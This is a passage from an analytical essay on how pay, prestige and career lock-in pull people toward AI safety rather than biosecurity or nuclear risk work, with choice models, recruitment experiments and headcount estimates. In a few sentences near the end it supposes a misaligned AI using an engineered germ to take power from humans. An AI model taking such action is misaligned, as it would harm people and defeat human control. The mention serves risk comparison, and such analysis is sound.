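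Bengio has a stake in this because he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. An engineer who leaves a lab for LawZero loses little standing among people who admire Bengio and still works on AI. His letter could therefore change which AI employers people respect without leading anyone to move into biosecurity.

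Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in July 2026 that some nonprofit and government posts matter more than another senior job at a lab. His claim is about where a person would be most useful, but students may take time to admire those posts, especially if they have never met anyone who holds one.

### Honors in other fields

Some honors for work in biosecurity and nuclear policy are better known than any in AI safety. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, and Nihon Hidankyo, which represents Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, won it in 2024. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman won the 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine for discoveries that made mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 possible. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis have also won Nobel Prizes, but for advancing AI or using it in science rather than for making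 it safe.

Beginners can earn professional respect in these fields as well, though students in a group that talks mainly about AI wouldn't notice it. A Scoville fellowship leads to further opportunities in Washington's arms control circles, and public health officials admire people who have served in the CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service. Among career diplomats, a junior post on a treaty negotiation could easily earn more respect than a job at a technology company.

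A Nobel Prize has the disadvantage of coming late, since it usually rewards decades of work and goes to someone much older than a graduate choosing a career. A fellowship can make a 22-year-old feel like an insider within weeks, and AI safety offers many more fellowships than other catastrophic risk fields do.

### Work that the public doesn't see

Biosecurity researchers can't always publish their most important findings. Explaining how to make a virus spread more easily, or how to get an order for dangerous DNA past a supplier's checks, could help an attacker. A researcher who discovers such a method may do best to tell only a few officials and companies. Her friends then won't hear about it, and a future employer may have to rely on a reference to confirm that her work was valuable.

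A dispute over bird flu research shows how unevenly fame can be distributed. By 2011, two teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, became well known far beyond virology, but very few people could name anyone on the board that had to weigh the danger.

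Secrecy limits recognition in AI safety too, since labs keep a lot of their work confidential. But once a company has fixed a weakness in a chatbot, the researcher who found it can often explain publicly how it worked. A biological weakness may stay dangerous for years, because no software update can fix it in everyone. Secrecy is less of a problem for the graduate, because most of what turns up in sewage is ordinary and safe to publish. But if her warning helped officials stop an outbreak at 50 cases, many people would assume that it had never been much of a threat.

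Nuclear arms control has lost the public attention that once made it a cause for young people. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the arms race, and the following year around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. A student who chose to work on arms control then hardly needed to explain why. Public fear faded after the Cold War, and some of the field's largest funders later left.

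Interest in nuclear risk does return from time to time. *Oppenheimer* won the Academy Award for best picture in 2024, but a film about physicists in the 1940s doesn't show a student what an arms control analyst does today. Greater danger doesn't reliably raise the field's standing either. Members of effective altruism gave nuclear security a lower priority in 2024 than in 2020, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons. Pedersen and Moss think money may be part of the explanation, because ratings for many causes peaked when the movement's funding was growing and fell after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by one of the movement's largest donors.

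## How pay and standing change career choices

Some people starting their careers would take the better-paid job almost whatever it was. Others have wanted to work on pandemics since school and would need an enormous offer to switch. The effect of a pay gap depends on how common each group is, and researchers know much less about that than about what the jobs pay.

### A simple model of the choice

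Suppose each member of a group of beginners has two offers, one in AI and one in another field that deals with catastrophic risk. Economists often describe a choice like this with a formula for the odds:

Odds of choosing AI = (AI pay ÷ other pay)^β × K

The odds are the number of people who choose AI for each person who doesn't, so odds of 3 mean that 75% choose AI. The exponent β (beta) measures how strongly people respond to pay. If β is 0, they ignore it, and if β is 1, doubling AI pay doubles the odds. K covers everything else, mainly prestige and people's beliefs about which risk is worse. If K is 1, the group splits evenly when pay is equal.

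If the AI job pays $250,000 and the other $85,000, AI pays 2.9 times as much, and the formula gives these shares choosing AI:

| Share choosing AI at equal pay | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (K = 0.25) | 30% | 42% | 68% |
| 33% (K = 0.5) | 46% | 60% | 81% |
| 50% (K = 1) | 63% | 75% | 90% |
| 67% (K = 2) | 77% | 85% | 95% |

The three values of β are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them. In a group that would split evenly at equal pay, more than a third still choose the other field at the lowest β, but only a tenth do at the highest.

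A beginner who compares only headline salaries also responds to a bigger pay gap than she really faces. The engineer's lab offer is 2.7 times her nonprofit offer on headline salary, but only about twice after tax, living costs and the other adjustments. With β and K both at 1, using the adjusted figures lowers AI's share from 73% to 66%.

Prestige enters through K, and the formula can express its effect as an equivalent change in pay. If admiration for AI work doubles K, the effect is the same as doubling AI pay when β is 1, raising it by 41% when β is 2, or quadrupling it when β is 0.5. So the less people care about pay, the more a biosecurity employer has to spend to make up for a lack of prestige.

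Pay affects undecided people most. When β is 1, the gap adds 25 percentage points to AI's share in an evenly split group, but only 3 points in a group where 95% would have chosen AI anyway. Pay could sway someone like the computational biology graduate, who has no firm view on which danger is worse.

Counting how many people enter each field isn't enough to estimate β. If 75% of a class goes into AI, pay may have drawn them there, or the whole class may have ignored pay and 75% thought AI mattered more. Separating these explanations requires changing the pay while keeping the job the same.

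### How strongly people respond

Mexico's government ran such an experiment in 2011 while hiring 350 community development agents for some of its poorest municipalities. Recruiters announced a salary of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, *Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2013).

The higher salary attracted 26% more applicants per site and raised the share of chosen candidates who ended up in the job by 35%. Together, these effects amount to about 70% more recruits for a third more pay. Dal Bó and colleagues put the elasticity, the percentage change in recruits for each 1% change in pay, at about 2.15. In the model, the elasticity is close to β when only a small share of people choose the job, so the Mexican result suggests a β of around 2.

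That number may not apply to the graduate. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, so most of them weren't comparing two good offers. The estimated increase in applications was also imprecise enough that it could be due to chance. And nobody knows whether the effect of a salary that is a third higher scales proportionally to one that is three times as high.

Students choosing a subject seem to respond less to pay. Wiswall and Zafar (2015) gave undergraduates at New York University accurate figures on what people with different degrees earn, then recorded how their expectations and intended subjects changed. Expected earnings affected their choices, but less than differences in taste did. Wiswall and Zafar also warn that students tend to expect higher earnings in subjects they like, so ignoring this overestimates the effect of money. Similarly, someone who already finds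 AI fascinating may have looked up what it pays.

None of these people were choosing between AI and biosecurity. A researcher could estimate β for that choice by showing master's students pairs of realistic job offers with randomly varied salaries, although people may give salary less weight in a survey than in a real decision. Records of real offers to people who finish fellowships would be better evidence.

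### Lessons from finance

Critics have long accused banks and trading firms of drawing talented people away from more useful work. Philippon and Reshef (2012) found that Americans in finance earned about the same as similarly educated workers in other industries until 1990, but 50% more by 2006. The finance workforce also became more skilled after the 1980s, which is consistent with the industry drawing talent from other work.

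Studies with better measures of talent reach a different conclusion. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2023) used Swedish records that include tests of reasoning and personality. They found that as pay in finance rose relative to pay elsewhere, the people entering the industry did not become more talented, either on average or at the top. Shu (2016) followed people who graduated from MIT between 1994 and 2012. Among science and engineering graduates, those with the best grades were less likely to start in finance, and good grades were the strongest predictor of later patents.

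So an industry can raise its pay a great deal without hiring many of the best scientists. The number of finance jobs may have limited the inflow, or employers may have wanted qualities that the tests didn't measure. Another possible reason is that many of the best science students wanted to do science, which a trading job couldn't offer.

That last reason makes the finance studies less reassuring about AI. A good student who loved research had to give it up to work at a bank, but at a frontier lab she can work on difficult research problems and still earn a high salary. The finance results are a better guide to the labs' product and sales jobs, which few keen scientists would want for their own sake.

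### What scientists give up to do science

Many scientists accept lower pay for work they like, but this is hard to see in ordinary salary data because the best scientists get offers with both higher pay and more interesting work. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) removes differences in ability by comparing the offers that each postdoctoral biologist received before choosing a job. Jobs with more scientific freedom, such as permission to publish, had salaries roughly a fifth to a quarter lower.

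A 25% discount is substantial, but a nonprofit that offers $85,000 to someone who could earn $250,000 is asking for 66%. A typical biologist would probably not accept that for love of the work alone. She would also need to believe that the job did a lot of good, or to dislike what the lab does.

The discount also varies from person to person. *The Price of Silence*, on what companies must pay scientists to give up publishing, found that more able scientists wanted more money, and that those who published mainly to advance knowledge wanted more than those who published mainly to help their careers. An AI lab that keeps its biological findings secret may therefore have to pay the most for the biologists it most wants, while a nonprofit that lets them publish can offer them something besides salary.

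### Who applies when the pay goes up

A higher salary can change how many people apply and also what kind of people they are, which economists call a selection effect. Employers who want committed staff worry that good pay will attract people who care mainly about money. Three field experiments tested this in public service jobs, and their results differ.

In Mexico, Dal Bó and colleagues found no such drawback. Applicants at the better-paid sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs, did better on a reasoning test, and scored higher on a standard questionnaire about commitment to public service. The questionnaire results call for caution because applicants were describing themselves while trying to get a job, though those at the lower-paid sites had the same incentive to look good. The study covered recruitment, not how well people later did the work.

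Zambia's health ministry asked researchers whether offering a career would attract people with "less sense of community", as Oriana Bandiera, one of the researchers, recalled in the American Economic Association's *Does offering more career advancement attract less motivated workers?*. The ministry was hiring two community health assistants for each of 167 rural communities. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting experiment. Posters in half of 48 districts promised a chance to rise to nurse or clinical officer, while posters in the other half invited people to serve their neighbors. Neither poster mentioned a salary.

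The career posters attracted applicants with better exam scores. On average these applicants seemed less concerned with helping others, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. There was no such difference among the top-ranked applicants, and the hiring panels gave a lot of weight to ability. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in their work came from who had applied.

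Assistants recruited with career posters made 29% more household visits than the other group and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health center, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by a quarter. They also didn't leave quickly for better jobs. By 2019, only five of the 307 assistants from both groups had applied for training that would lead to a higher post.

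Ashraf and colleagues attribute the result to what able people could earn elsewhere. Suppose a job pays $600 a month, and the satisfaction of helping is worth at most $400 to anyone. Someone who could earn $1,000 elsewhere will apply only if she gets the full $400 of satisfaction. If career prospects make the job worth $800, people who could earn up to $1,200 may apply, and again the most able of them must be the most committed. The prospects also attract less committed people with lower-paying alternatives, which lowers applicants' average commitment. An employer who hires the most able applicants avoids most of these people.

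A study in Uganda had the opposite result. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting village women as promoters, who would give health advice and sell products such as soap, keeping a profit on each sale. In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno 2019), each village got one of three leaflets about the earnings. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, one leaflet advertised up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), another up to 30,000, and the third at least 7,000 (about $2). All three were true because promoters' earnings varied so much.

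The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But it discouraged women who had volunteered in health care before. The women recruited with it were less likely to give large sums when asked to donate privately to a health charity. Donating is better evidence of motivation than answers to a questionnaire. After two years, these women were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those recruited with the lowest figure. They also carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers.

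Some of the promoters who quit may have been disappointed by their pay, since few ever earned 200,000 shillings. Ashraf and colleagues point out that promoters in Uganda who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to leave. So the extra departures are not all evidence of weaker commitment. The private donations and the volunteers' reluctance to apply are harder to explain by disappointment.

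### Why the experiments disagree

The women in Uganda knew little about the job, so they used the advertised earnings to guess what it involved. *Does higher pay always attract better candidates?* (Deserranno, 2015) calls this a signal. The high figure made the job look more like selling and less like health work. When advertised pay was lower, 40% of women thought making money took priority over helping the community, compared with 47% when it was highest. Mexico's advertisements and Zambia's posters described jobs that were plainly public service, so applicants had less reason to think better terms meant a different kind of work.

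In the model, pay can therefore change K. An employer who raises a salary increases the pay ratio but may also make the job look less useful, and the people who care most about usefulness will respond to that.

How selective employers can be also matters. In Zambia, more than seven people applied for each position, and panels looked closely at their exam results. BRAC's recruiters had two or three women to choose from in each village. With so few applicants, an employer is likely to hire some who applied for the money.

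Higher pay may also change how committed applicants are to public service. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, a higher wage lowers applicants' average commitment if commitment is unrelated to earning power. If people who could earn more elsewhere also tend to be more committed, a higher wage can raise both the average earning power and the average commitment of applicants. Their results fit the second case, but nobody knows which case describes young people interested in catastrophic risk.

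### Whether high salaries weaken commitment

According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), an unnamed source said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, describes his concern as keeping people who are genuinely committed to the mission.

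Many people found this funny. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* quotes replies such as "Local man discovers economy" and reports that the engineer Gergely Orosz found the complaint strange coming from a company that reportedly pays more than any other lab. But Amodei could be right about the effect and still think the salaries are necessary, because a lab that paid much less might lose its best researchers to rivals.

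Anthropic tries to screen for commitment in an interview about values that every candidate must pass. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety. The question may vary because Anthropic gives interviewers suggested questions rather than a full script. Two former employees said the question about money was new, but candidates were describing it online in 2025.

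The question isn't a very strong test, because a candidate who has read about it knows which answer the company wants. Some candidates spend over $4,000 on private coaching, according to Fore. One candidate wrote anonymously that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. If that answer counted against them, a less honest candidate with the same feelings would have done better.

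The question might still do some good by discouraging people from applying. After the Ugandan study, BRAC changed its recruitment to emphasize volunteering and say less about earnings. A lab can't hide its pay, but it can make clear that it might one day choose safety over the share price, and a few people who want only the money may go elsewhere.

The Zambian results are less reassuring for a lab than they seem. They depend on able applicants giving something up, because someone who could earn more elsewhere must have another reason to apply. Hardly any employer pays more than Anthropic, so an able person who applies there gives up little and reveals little about her motives. Anthropic can be extremely selective about ability, but that won't automatically bring in the most committed applicants.

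The same reasoning supports higher pay at nonprofits. METR pays its researchers well, but they still give up stock that could be worth a fortune. A biosecurity group that raised a salary from $100,000 to $150,000 would attract people with better alternatives, and the most able of them would still be making a sacrifice. The group would need enough applicants to choose from and some way to judge them. It should also describe the job clearly, so that applicants don't have to guess its purpose from the salary.

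Members of the effective altruism movement have argued about this. One worried that organizations that regularly paid more than $150,000, or more than 120% of the market rate, might attract less altruistic people. A less altruistic researcher might choose the most stimulating questions over the most useful ones, and a less altruistic manager might hire people like herself. The member suggested paying about 80% of the market rate, and a smaller share for the best-paid jobs, so that someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere would get about $120,000. High pay might also deter the most altruistic applicants, who could assume that a good candidate would fill the job without them.

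A reply pointed out that willingness to accept low pay isn't the same as good judgment about how to help. Many people in the wider charity sector work for very little and have no interest in comparing causes, while some devoted effective altruists wouldn't take a large pay cut. The reply cited survey research that found a correlation of only about 0.24 between generosity toward strangers and a preference for the most effective ways of helping. Another member doubted that the survey measured these traits well enough to settle the question, and noted that a similar comparison gave 0.39. With either correlation, many generous people could still care little about effectiveness.

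Low pay tests commitment in a way that applicants can't fake by learning what effective altruists like to hear, because they have to accept, say, $50,000 less a year. Accounting researchers have also found in laboratory experiments that people who chose a mission-driven employer with below-market pay worked harder and cooperated better than those who chose one that paid more. But low pay also excludes committed people who support their parents or have large debts, so an employer who relies on it may end up with staff from comfortable families.

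If high pay mostly attracts people who care little about the mission, as Amodei worries, the labs are probably hiring them away from other technology companies, and biosecurity loses few people it would have hired. The greater threat to biosecurity is that the same pay also draws people who care a great deal, because a committed biologist who could do useful work in either field could choose the lab with a clear conscience.

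### Why early choices last

Beginners' responses to pay would matter less if they could easily change fields later. Suppose pay draws 75 of 100 beginners into AI and the two salaries then become equal. Ten years later, 59 of the 100 will be in AI if 5% of the people in each field switch every year, and 70 will be if only 1% switch. These rates are invented, but evidence from other careers suggests that a first job can have lasting effects.

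Oyer (2008) studied Stanford business graduates and found that more of them went to Wall Street when the stock market had done well during their studies. Those who started there were also much more likely to be working there years later. Students can't control how the market does while they study, so an existing preference for finance can't fully explain this pattern, and starting in the industry must have led many of them to stay.

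Skills are one reason pay has a limited effect on what people choose to work on. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for research on particular topics. Scientists were far more likely to apply if the topic resembled their earlier work, and the amount of money mattered much less. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

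An earlier version of Myers' study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considers a small difference in topic, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This money is for research, not the scientist's own pay, so the estimate doesn't give a value for β. The published version found that the scientists who took up these offers may be productive enough to justify the extra cost.

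Someone just out of a master's degree has much less to give up than a professor with a laboratory, so she should be easier to redirect, and the first few years are a good time for either field to recruit her. After that, switching may become harder in one direction than the other. If the graduate spends five years at an AI lab, her programming will still be useful to the sewage nonprofit, but her knowledge of sequencing will be out of date. Five years in biosecurity, by contrast, may make her more attractive to the AI labs.

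*Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of lecture slides, summarizes the economist Paula Stephan's argument that doctoral training takes years, job prospects are hard to predict, and students often lack information about how recent graduates have fared. They go ahead largely because they love the subject. A biology student starting a doctorate now can't know what an AI lab will pay in 2032, when she might finish.

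Contacts and interests also keep people in a field when they change employers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, and much of his work there investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He then left for a job at the AI company Anthropic, helping to design the character of its model, Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A young researcher's colleagues are likely to hear about openings in their own field first and to know the people hiring.

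Spending habits make a pay cut harder to take over time. At average US prices, the engineer would have about $129,000 a year to spend at the lab and $66,000 at the nonprofit. Suppose she then takes on $40,000 a year in commitments that she can't easily drop, such as a mortgage and school fees. She would have $89,000 left at the lab and $26,000 at the nonprofit, so the ratio rises from about 2 to 3.4. If she compares these remaining amounts, her chance of choosing the lab rises from 66% to 77% in the model with β and K at 1.

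Unvested shares give people a more direct reason to stay. An employee with $100,000 of stock due to vest next year loses it if she leaves now, and she may face the same problem every year as long as the lab keeps giving her new grants. But stock can also make it easier to leave once people have sold it. An early Anthropic employee who sold a few million dollars' worth could pay off the mortgage and live comfortably on a nonprofit salary.

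## When the pull toward AI becomes misallocation

People are misallocated across fields if moving one person from AI to another catastrophic risk would do more good. This can be true even if AI is the greater danger, because it depends on how much one more person would add to each field. If a thousand people already work on AI safety and hardly anyone works on engineered pandemics, the next person may do more good working on pandemics.

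The test compares people who reduce AI risk with people who reduce other risks. A product job at an AI lab reduces neither kind of risk, so drawing a biologist into one would be a misallocation on almost anyone's view of the risks, unless she donated much of her pay. It is harder to say whether the computational biology graduate should join a safety team.

### How many people work on each risk

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 2025 total, 620 were at technical organizations and 489 were at organizations that work on policy, advocacy and related research. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety.

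The estimate has errors in both directions. McAleese put a Cambridge research center at 25 people, though one of its employees thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice. But an academic who works on technical safety replied that many researchers do such work at institutions that don't call it AI safety, and thought the undercount was the larger problem. The list puts Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40, although the company employs hundreds of people on safety.

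The field has also grown since then. More than 2,000 people were due to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, and if a third of them found jobs in the field, it would now have about 1,800 people. The companies still seem to have few safety staff. Olson (2026) suggested in March, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

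Biosecurity is a much smaller field on the narrowest definition. Chris Bakerlee of Coefficient Giving counted about 160 people in the world working full-time to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival. He included everyone at organizations devoted to the problem, but left out people who work on biosecurity part-time or whose work helps only incidentally. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* (2026) cites this count and adds that perhaps fewer than 30 people work specifically on layered defenses, such as respirators, clean indoor air and early detection. The fellowship planned to take at least 20 people, so one class could noticeably enlarge that group.

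A broader definition gives much larger figures. The US will spend $27 billion on biodefense in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, and world spending on preventing and limiting outbreaks was about $130 billion a year by one 2024 estimate. Little of this targets the worst pandemics, but some of it must help against them. If 1% of the $130 billion were as useful as targeted spending, it would equal $1.3 billion a year of targeted spending, more than eight times what Coefficient Giving had given biosecurity so far in 2026. AI safety has no related area of public spending that large.

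Nobody seems to have made a similar count for nuclear risk. *Nuclear weapons safety and security career review* mentions "several hundred people" who contribute to decisions that affect the risk of nuclear war, but only in passing. Funding gives a rough idea of the size of the nonprofit side. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance* puts the budget of the new funders' consortium at $10.2 million for an initial two years, enough to employ about 50 people at $100,000 a year each. Public health employs so many people that AI labs could hire every biologist they want without noticeably shrinking it.

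### A model of the best split

Suppose A people work on AI safety and B people work on biosecurity. A simple formula for the good they do is:

Total good = a × ln A + b × ln B

Here a and b stand for the importance of the two risks, and ln is the natural logarithm. With a logarithm, doubling a field does the same amount of good whatever its size, so growing from 10 people to 20 helps as much as growing from 1,000 to 2,000. This is a reasonable guess if the first recruits take the most useful projects and later recruits take what is left.

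One more person adds a ÷ A in AI safety and b ÷ B in biosecurity. When these are equal, nobody can do more good by switching fields. That happens when A ÷ B equals a ÷ b, so each field's best share of people equals its share of the total importance.

To take an older example, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century was 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.) On these figures, AI is three times as important, and the best split is 75% to 25%. A survey from around the same period found that 18% of engaged effective altruists worked on AI alignment and 4% on biosecurity. Between those two groups, the split was 82% to 18%.

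Someone who worked in biosecurity used these numbers to argue that more people should join biosecurity, since AI had 4.5 times as many people but was only three times as important. This advice is right under the model, in which the next recruit would have done 1.5 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI.

The total loss was small, however. It can be expressed as the fraction of people that a perfectly divided workforce could do without and still achieve as much. If s is AI's best share and x is its actual share:

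D = s × ln(s ÷ x) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s) ÷ (1 − x))

Loss = 1 − e^(−D)

When s is 75% and x is 82%, the loss is 1.4%. A workforce of 1,000 split this way does as much good as 986 people split perfectly. Only about 7 people in 100 are in the wrong field, and they still do useful work there.

A moderate excess of people in AI causes little loss, but the loss grows quickly as another field empties. If 97% of people worked in AI and 3% in biosecurity, and the best split were still 75% to 25%, the loss would be 29%, and the next recruit would do almost 11 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI.

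### What the recent counts imply

McAleese's 1,100 and Bakerlee's 160 give a split of 87% AI to 13% biology. Whether AI's share is too large depends on whose risk estimates the model uses. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, puts existential risk at about 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology. The table uses the endpoints and midpoints of these ranges.

| Risk estimates | Best split, AI to biosecurity | Good the next person does in biosecurity, relative to AI | Loss at today's split |
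|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: AI 10%, pandemics 3.3% | 75% to 25% | 2.3 times as much | 5.4% |
| Cotra: AI 20%, biology 3% | 87% to 13% | About the same | About 0% |
| Cotra: AI 25%, biology 2% | 93% to 7% | About half as much | 1.4% |
| Cotra: AI 30%, biology 1% | 97% to 3% | About a quarter as much | 5.4% |

In the last two rows, the loss comes from having too many people in biosecurity. So two people who both think AI is the greater danger can reach opposite conclusions from the same head counts. On Ord's estimates, 155 people should move from AI safety to biosecurity, which would almost double the size of biosecurity. Moving just 40 of them would remove half of the loss.

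The number of people already in each field also matters. If AI safety now has 2,000 people and biosecurity still has 160, the next person would do equal good in either field at Cotra's midpoints, but more than four times as much good in biosecurity on Ord's estimates.

The best split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If total good grew with the square root of each field's size, returns would diminish more slowly, and the more important field should get a larger share. Ord's estimates would then give a best split of 90% to 10%, which is close to today's. Nobody has measured how returns diminish in either field.

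The model also treats people as interchangeable. If the graduate would be typical in AI safety but twice as useful as a typical recruit in biosecurity, because she can both sequence germs and write the software, her figure doubles in every row. At Cotra's midpoints, she would then do slightly more good working on the sewage data than in AI safety, even if most people should still choose AI safety.

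Nuclear weapons show a more basic limit of dividing people among fields by existential risk. Ord put existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, which would give the field less than 1% of the people, or about a dozen if the three fields together had 1,500. It already has several hundred. But existential risk includes only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, so a war that killed a billion people might barely count. Anyone who also wants to prevent such a war has to give the field much more weight. *Nuclear weapons safety and security career review* adds that a nuclear war might leave the survivors less able to withstand another disaster, such as a pandemic during a nuclear winter.

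### Cotra's case for moving to biosecurity

Cotra thinks a number of generalists should probably leave AI for biosecurity, even though her own estimates don't clearly show that biosecurity should get more people. She uses "generalists" to mean people who are good at analysis, writing, running organizations and getting things done. She argues that biology is much more neglected than AI and has plenty of straightforward work that could take "a big bite out of the problem". Such work is harder to find in AI, especially outside technical safety.

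This claim concerns how much a person can achieve, which the model leaves out. At her midpoints, the two fields would be equally good choices if a given percentage increase in staff reduced the field's own risk 1.8 times as effectively in biosecurity as in AI safety. At the ends of her ranges least favorable to biosecurity, it would have to be 4.4 times as effective.

Biosecurity could pass the lower of these tests. An attacker could design an enormous variety of germs, but a germ can enter the body in only a few ways, mainly through the lungs, mouth and skin. A good respirator therefore protects its wearer even if nobody predicted the germ, as *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* points out. Suitable respirators and air filters already exist, and most of the remaining work is making, storing and distributing them.

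The projects also tend to have goals that people can check, whereas someone working on AI policy may never find out whether a memo made the world safer. For example, Bakerlee wants someone to write a tested guide that lets untrained people turn a bedroom into a cleanroom, with a thousandth as many particles in the air as outside. Colleagues who tried it with tape and towels cut the particles that are hardest to filter thirtyfold.

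But a clear goal can still be hard to reach. Bakerlee hopes that by the end of 2027 at least three countries will have enough respirators to protect all their essential workers for six months. Governments or donors would have to pay for equipment that may sit in warehouses for decades, so a generalist who switches to biosecurity to escape politics may still have to deal with a lot of it.

Cotra's advice applies most to people with a background in engineering or physical science who like solving technical problems but aren't suited to machine-learning research. She also mentions people who are unhappy because they can't tell whether their AI work does any good. She says that biology isn't her field and that her estimate of the size of the risk comes largely from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. His team wants people to run the biosecurity projects it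 funds, though it presumably also knows better than most which ones lack staff.

Someone asked whether Cotra's figure for biology included attacks that AI makes possible. She thought it covered people who use AI to make a worse germ and release it, deliberately or by accident. It leaves out a misaligned AI that uses a germ to take power from humans. Respirators would also help against that, so she conceded that her comparison makes AI look somewhat more important than it should.

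Suppose a tenth of the 25% risk Cotra assigns to AI involved engineered germs that biodefense could stop. Biosecurity would then address a risk of 4.5% instead of 2%, and at today's head counts the next person would do about 1.2 times as much good there as in AI safety. The tenth is an invented figure, though, and an AI capable of taking over might use another method if germs didn't work. Cotra doubts that this correction is very large, because germs are only one route to a takeover.

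The same person objected that comparing chances of catastrophe ignores both the good AI could do if people steer it well and dangers such as a small group using AI to seize a country. Cotra agreed that these are strong reasons to stay in AI for anyone who cares about them and has the right skills. But she said most generalists in the field work on AI takeover and more ordinary misuse, so comparing the risks is fair to the work they do.

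Another reply doubted that biology poses an existential risk and complained that nobody would describe a plausible scenario. The example given in response was mirror life, bacteria that scientists might one day build from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognize them and natural predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread through soil, water and air. Nobody has built these bacteria, and the scientists who have studied the danger agree that nobody should. The example explains how biology could pose an existential risk, but it doesn't show whether 1% to 3% is the right figure.

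### The case that AI deserves the extra people

Many people who think hard about these risks believe that AI is the largest and most urgent. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting of leaders in the field shared their survey answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%. Their median estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of today's jobs was 2033.

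The group was far from a random sample, since people who doubt the danger rarely build a career around it. An earlier forecasting tournament included specialists and people with good forecasting records. Even without the most extreme tenth of answers, their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Someone whose estimate was near the bottom of that range would want nearly everyone in AI safety to work on something else.

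On average, even the leaders leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though they leaned strongly toward spending more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected powerful AI by 2032 wanted more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later wanted less.

Recent events favor the shorter forecasts. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grants now thinks transformative AI may arrive sooner than expected, because of rapid progress, AI agents that write code and the labs' revenue growth. If so, a person who wants to influence AI may have only a few years to do it, while a pandemic could come in any decade. But he also thinks most of Coefficient Giving's AI work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer, so the case for AI safety doesn't depend entirely on urgency.

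Urgency also leads to a more radical argument, that how AI turns out determines whether work on other risks matters at all. If AI goes well, it may design vaccines and build defenses far better than people can, and if it goes badly enough, nobody will be left to use stockpiled masks. On this argument, a young biologist should work on AI now in either case.

The argument is strongest against projects that take a long time. Suppose each year there is a 10% chance that AI makes a project pointless. A respirator stockpile that takes two years keeps 81% of its expected value, while a treaty that takes 15 years keeps 21%. If the biology student spends five years on a doctorate before starting, her work would keep 59% even if it took effect the day she graduated. Long training for AI safety work has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree.

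In the model, this argument reduces the importance of biosecurity. On Ord's estimates and today's head counts, the next person does 2.3 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI, so AI would have to remove 56% of the value of biosecurity work to make the two fields equal. A reader of the debate suggested that AI might reduce the value of other causes by 50% to 90%. A 50% reduction would leave biosecurity slightly ahead, but a 90% reduction would put it far behind.

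Cotra's figures shouldn't get this discount, because her 1% to 3% for biology already accounts for the possibility that superintelligent AI comes soon, and the discount would count it twice. That possibility is one reason her figure for biology is so far below her figure for AI.

### Rethink Priorities' reply

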